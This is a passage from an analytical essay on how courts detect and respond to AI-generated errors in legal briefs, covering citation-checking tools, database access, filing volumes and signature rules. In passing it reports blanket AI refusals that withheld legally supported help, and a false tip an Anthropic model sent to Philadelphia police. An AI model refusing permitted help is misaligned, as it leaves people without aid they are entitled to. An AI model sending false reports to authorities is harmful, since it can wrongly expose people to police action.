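This gives a false alarm rate of about 6% for Claude Code and 40% for GPT-5, if each flag concerns a different citation. If a court checked 10,000 citations of which 100 were false, Claude Code would catch 63 of them, miss 37, and raise about 640 false alarms. A clerk would read about 700 decisions instead of 10,000, but nine out of ten flags would be wrong, so no judge should issue an order to show cause because of a flag alone. If only 10 of the 10,000 citations were false, 99 out of 100 flags would be wrong. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer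 models probably raise fewer false alarms, but any system's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer.

*Commit or Abstain?* tested accepting Gemini's choice only when a second model agreed. This halved Gemini's wrong citations but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many needless checks one avoided error justifies. Ward's estimated loss from being caught was $7,425, and reading a decision for 15 minutes would cost her $75. If she had an even chance of being caught, a false citation would cost her as much on average as about 50 checks. If the error were so subtle that only one in ten came to light, the figure would be about 10. A self-interested lawyer therefore has less reason to look for errors that are harder to see, although they harm the client and the other side just as much. Even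 when one error counted as much as 10 needless checks, the best arrangement for most pairs of models in *Commit or Abstain?* sent more than half of the questions to a person.

Taranukhin and Shwartz think researchers should change how they define errors, by asking whether the law warrants each claim that could affect what a user does. The source must exist, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, have the legal rank the system gives it, and support the claim. The shop-lease decision in Ward's brief could meet the first four conditions without supporting the claim.

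Researchers tried this on six legal questions, writing three answers to each by hand and pairing every important claim with its source, which gave 42 pairs. The answers that stated the usual rule all cited a real source on the right topic, so they passed the ordinary checks even when the rule did not fit the facts. Blanket refusals avoided false claims but withheld help that the law supported. Because the researchers wrote the answers themselves, the exercise shows that people can apply the labels but does not estimate how often real systems fail. Courts could use the same five conditions on a reporting form to separate errors that a lookup catches from those that require reading.

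### Free tools and the people who need them

Anyone can use the Free Law Project's Citation Lookup for free to check whether a citation leads to a real case in CourtListener. The web page checks one citation at a time. A version for software developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, so a court could screen each filing for invented cases on the day it arrives. Hicks says the tool does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

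In Liu and colleagues' test, 132 of the correct citations could not be found on CourtListener, which lacks some real decisions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the case was invented. A court that relied on such software could accuse a self-represented litigant of inventing a real case. The litigant might struggle to respond, since a single search on a commercial database can cost up to $100.

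Canada shows that this gap is avoidable. Its lawyers' regulators maintain CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could describe checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that if American courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people without lawyers may give up on AI altogether. States have some power to improve access because their courts write many of the decisions that litigants need to check. Publishing all of these decisions free, with official page numbers, would help careful people avoid errors and also improve AI software.

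### More filings to check

Readiness also depends on how much courts have to handle. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. They found that self-representation rose mostly in cases that consist mainly of a well-organised story, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases. Self-represented cases were not ending any faster. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries they generated in their first 180 days was 158% above its average before generative AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or similar item that a court has to handle.

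If errors per document stayed the same, a 158% increase in documents would mean 158% more errors. Errors per document would have to fall by 61% to keep the total steady.

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle more than 90% of civil cases and have simpler rules, but the evidence there is weaker. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, driven by contract disputes. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators do not know whether AI caused the increase. Many contract cases are debt claims brought by companies, so even if AI did cause it, the new filers may not be people without lawyers.

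AI use is hard to measure directly. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, with one false alarm among 800 earlier complaints. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers, and that paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% in one study. The low false-alarm rate partly answers the first objection, at least for federal complaints, but the second suggests that 18% is too low.

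Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a study of four state courts, reports that one AI-text detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated detectors on filings in which judges had already found hallucinations and on filings from before ChatGPT. With that method, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley and may be ahead of other counties in using AI.

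### Whether uneven responses predict failure on harder errors

It is tempting to conclude from the state cases that courts are unprepared for what comes next. The argument goes:

1. Courts respond unevenly to fabricated citations.
2. This unevenness comes from a weakness in noticing, attributing, correcting or preventing errors.
3. Harder AI errors will require the same abilities to a greater degree.
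4. Courts will not improve enough before those errors become common.
5. So courts will handle harder AI errors badly.

The first premise is true of outcomes, although nobody has measured how far the facts of the cases justify the variation. The second premise is the weakest, because judges choose a fine after someone has noticed the error and identified the person responsible. In *HoosierVac*, the two judges who differed over the fine both knew what the lawyer had done. Their disagreement may be unfair to lawyers, but it isn't evidence of whether either judge would spot a misrepresented case.

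The rulings in which judges themselves adopted false law are better evidence than the uneven fines. The Georgia judge who signed the *Payne* order and the Fresno judge who copied a lawyer's brief both failed to notice errors, and the Fresno judge had received a warning. Basing the argument on these rulings makes it stronger but limits it to courts where judges rely on drafts without checking them.

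The third premise is partly wrong, because catching a misrepresented case takes a different skill from catching an invented one. Lawyers have always checked the cases their opponents cite for exaggeration. In *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers reported the false propositions five days after the brief arrived. A tenant without a lawyer would be unlikely to do that. Readiness for subtle errors may therefore differ less between Delaware and Georgia than between a corporate dispute and an eviction in the same state. The record gives some reason for pessimism on the fourth premise, since statewide rules on invented cases came slowly.

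Fabricated citations are unusually easy to detect, so catching them is weak evidence that a court will catch harder errors. A court that catches every invented case may still miss every misrepresented one. Failures to catch fabricated citations are still informative, because a judge who signs an order without the one-minute check that would expose a fake case is unlikely to have read the real cases closely enough to find a false description.

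The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit took the view in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026 that existing duties already cover AI errors. Calvert quotes its statement that duties of competence and candour apply "no matter the tools attorneys use". The Fifth Circuit had reasoned similarly when it considered making filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the result. It dropped the proposal after 13 public comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary.

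The objection holds for attributing errors, since Hersh had signed the brief and the judges needed no new rule to hold her responsible. It is much less convincing as an argument about preventing them. The Fifth Circuit had concluded that its existing rules were enough to deter misuse, but in *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. That does not prove the abandoned certificate would have worked. A duty also has no effect until someone notices the breach, and a needless concession may never be noticed. A signature rule also doesn't cover a false statement that no person signed, such as the tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

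**Signature rules assume that a person has read the document.** Richard Rollo, who signed the brief in *Leiske*, had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa. Will answered that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. So the signer can still be held responsible when the assumption is false. The rules work less well when every citation is accurate but the signer had no part in the reasoning. The litigators writing in Bloomberg Law observe that proving this is much harder than proving that a case does not exist.

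AI drafting makes it less realistic to assume that lawyers read every decision they cite. A chatbot can write a brief with 20 citations in minutes, but reading the decisions for 15 minutes each takes five hours. A lawyer who files more briefs because drafting takes less time will have to read faster, hire more readers or sign without reading. Utah's prescription pilot openly addresses the same limit on human attention by reducing physicians' review in stages.

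Lawyers who have software do their reading will break California's rule, which requires personal verification, but not Florida's, provided the citations are accurate. California's approach looks safer while the best systems in the benchmark still miss at least one misrepresentation in six, but that depends on how many a hurried lawyer would miss, and Liu and colleagues did not test lawyers on the same excerpts. Such a test would show whether personal reading still protects courts better than a good program.
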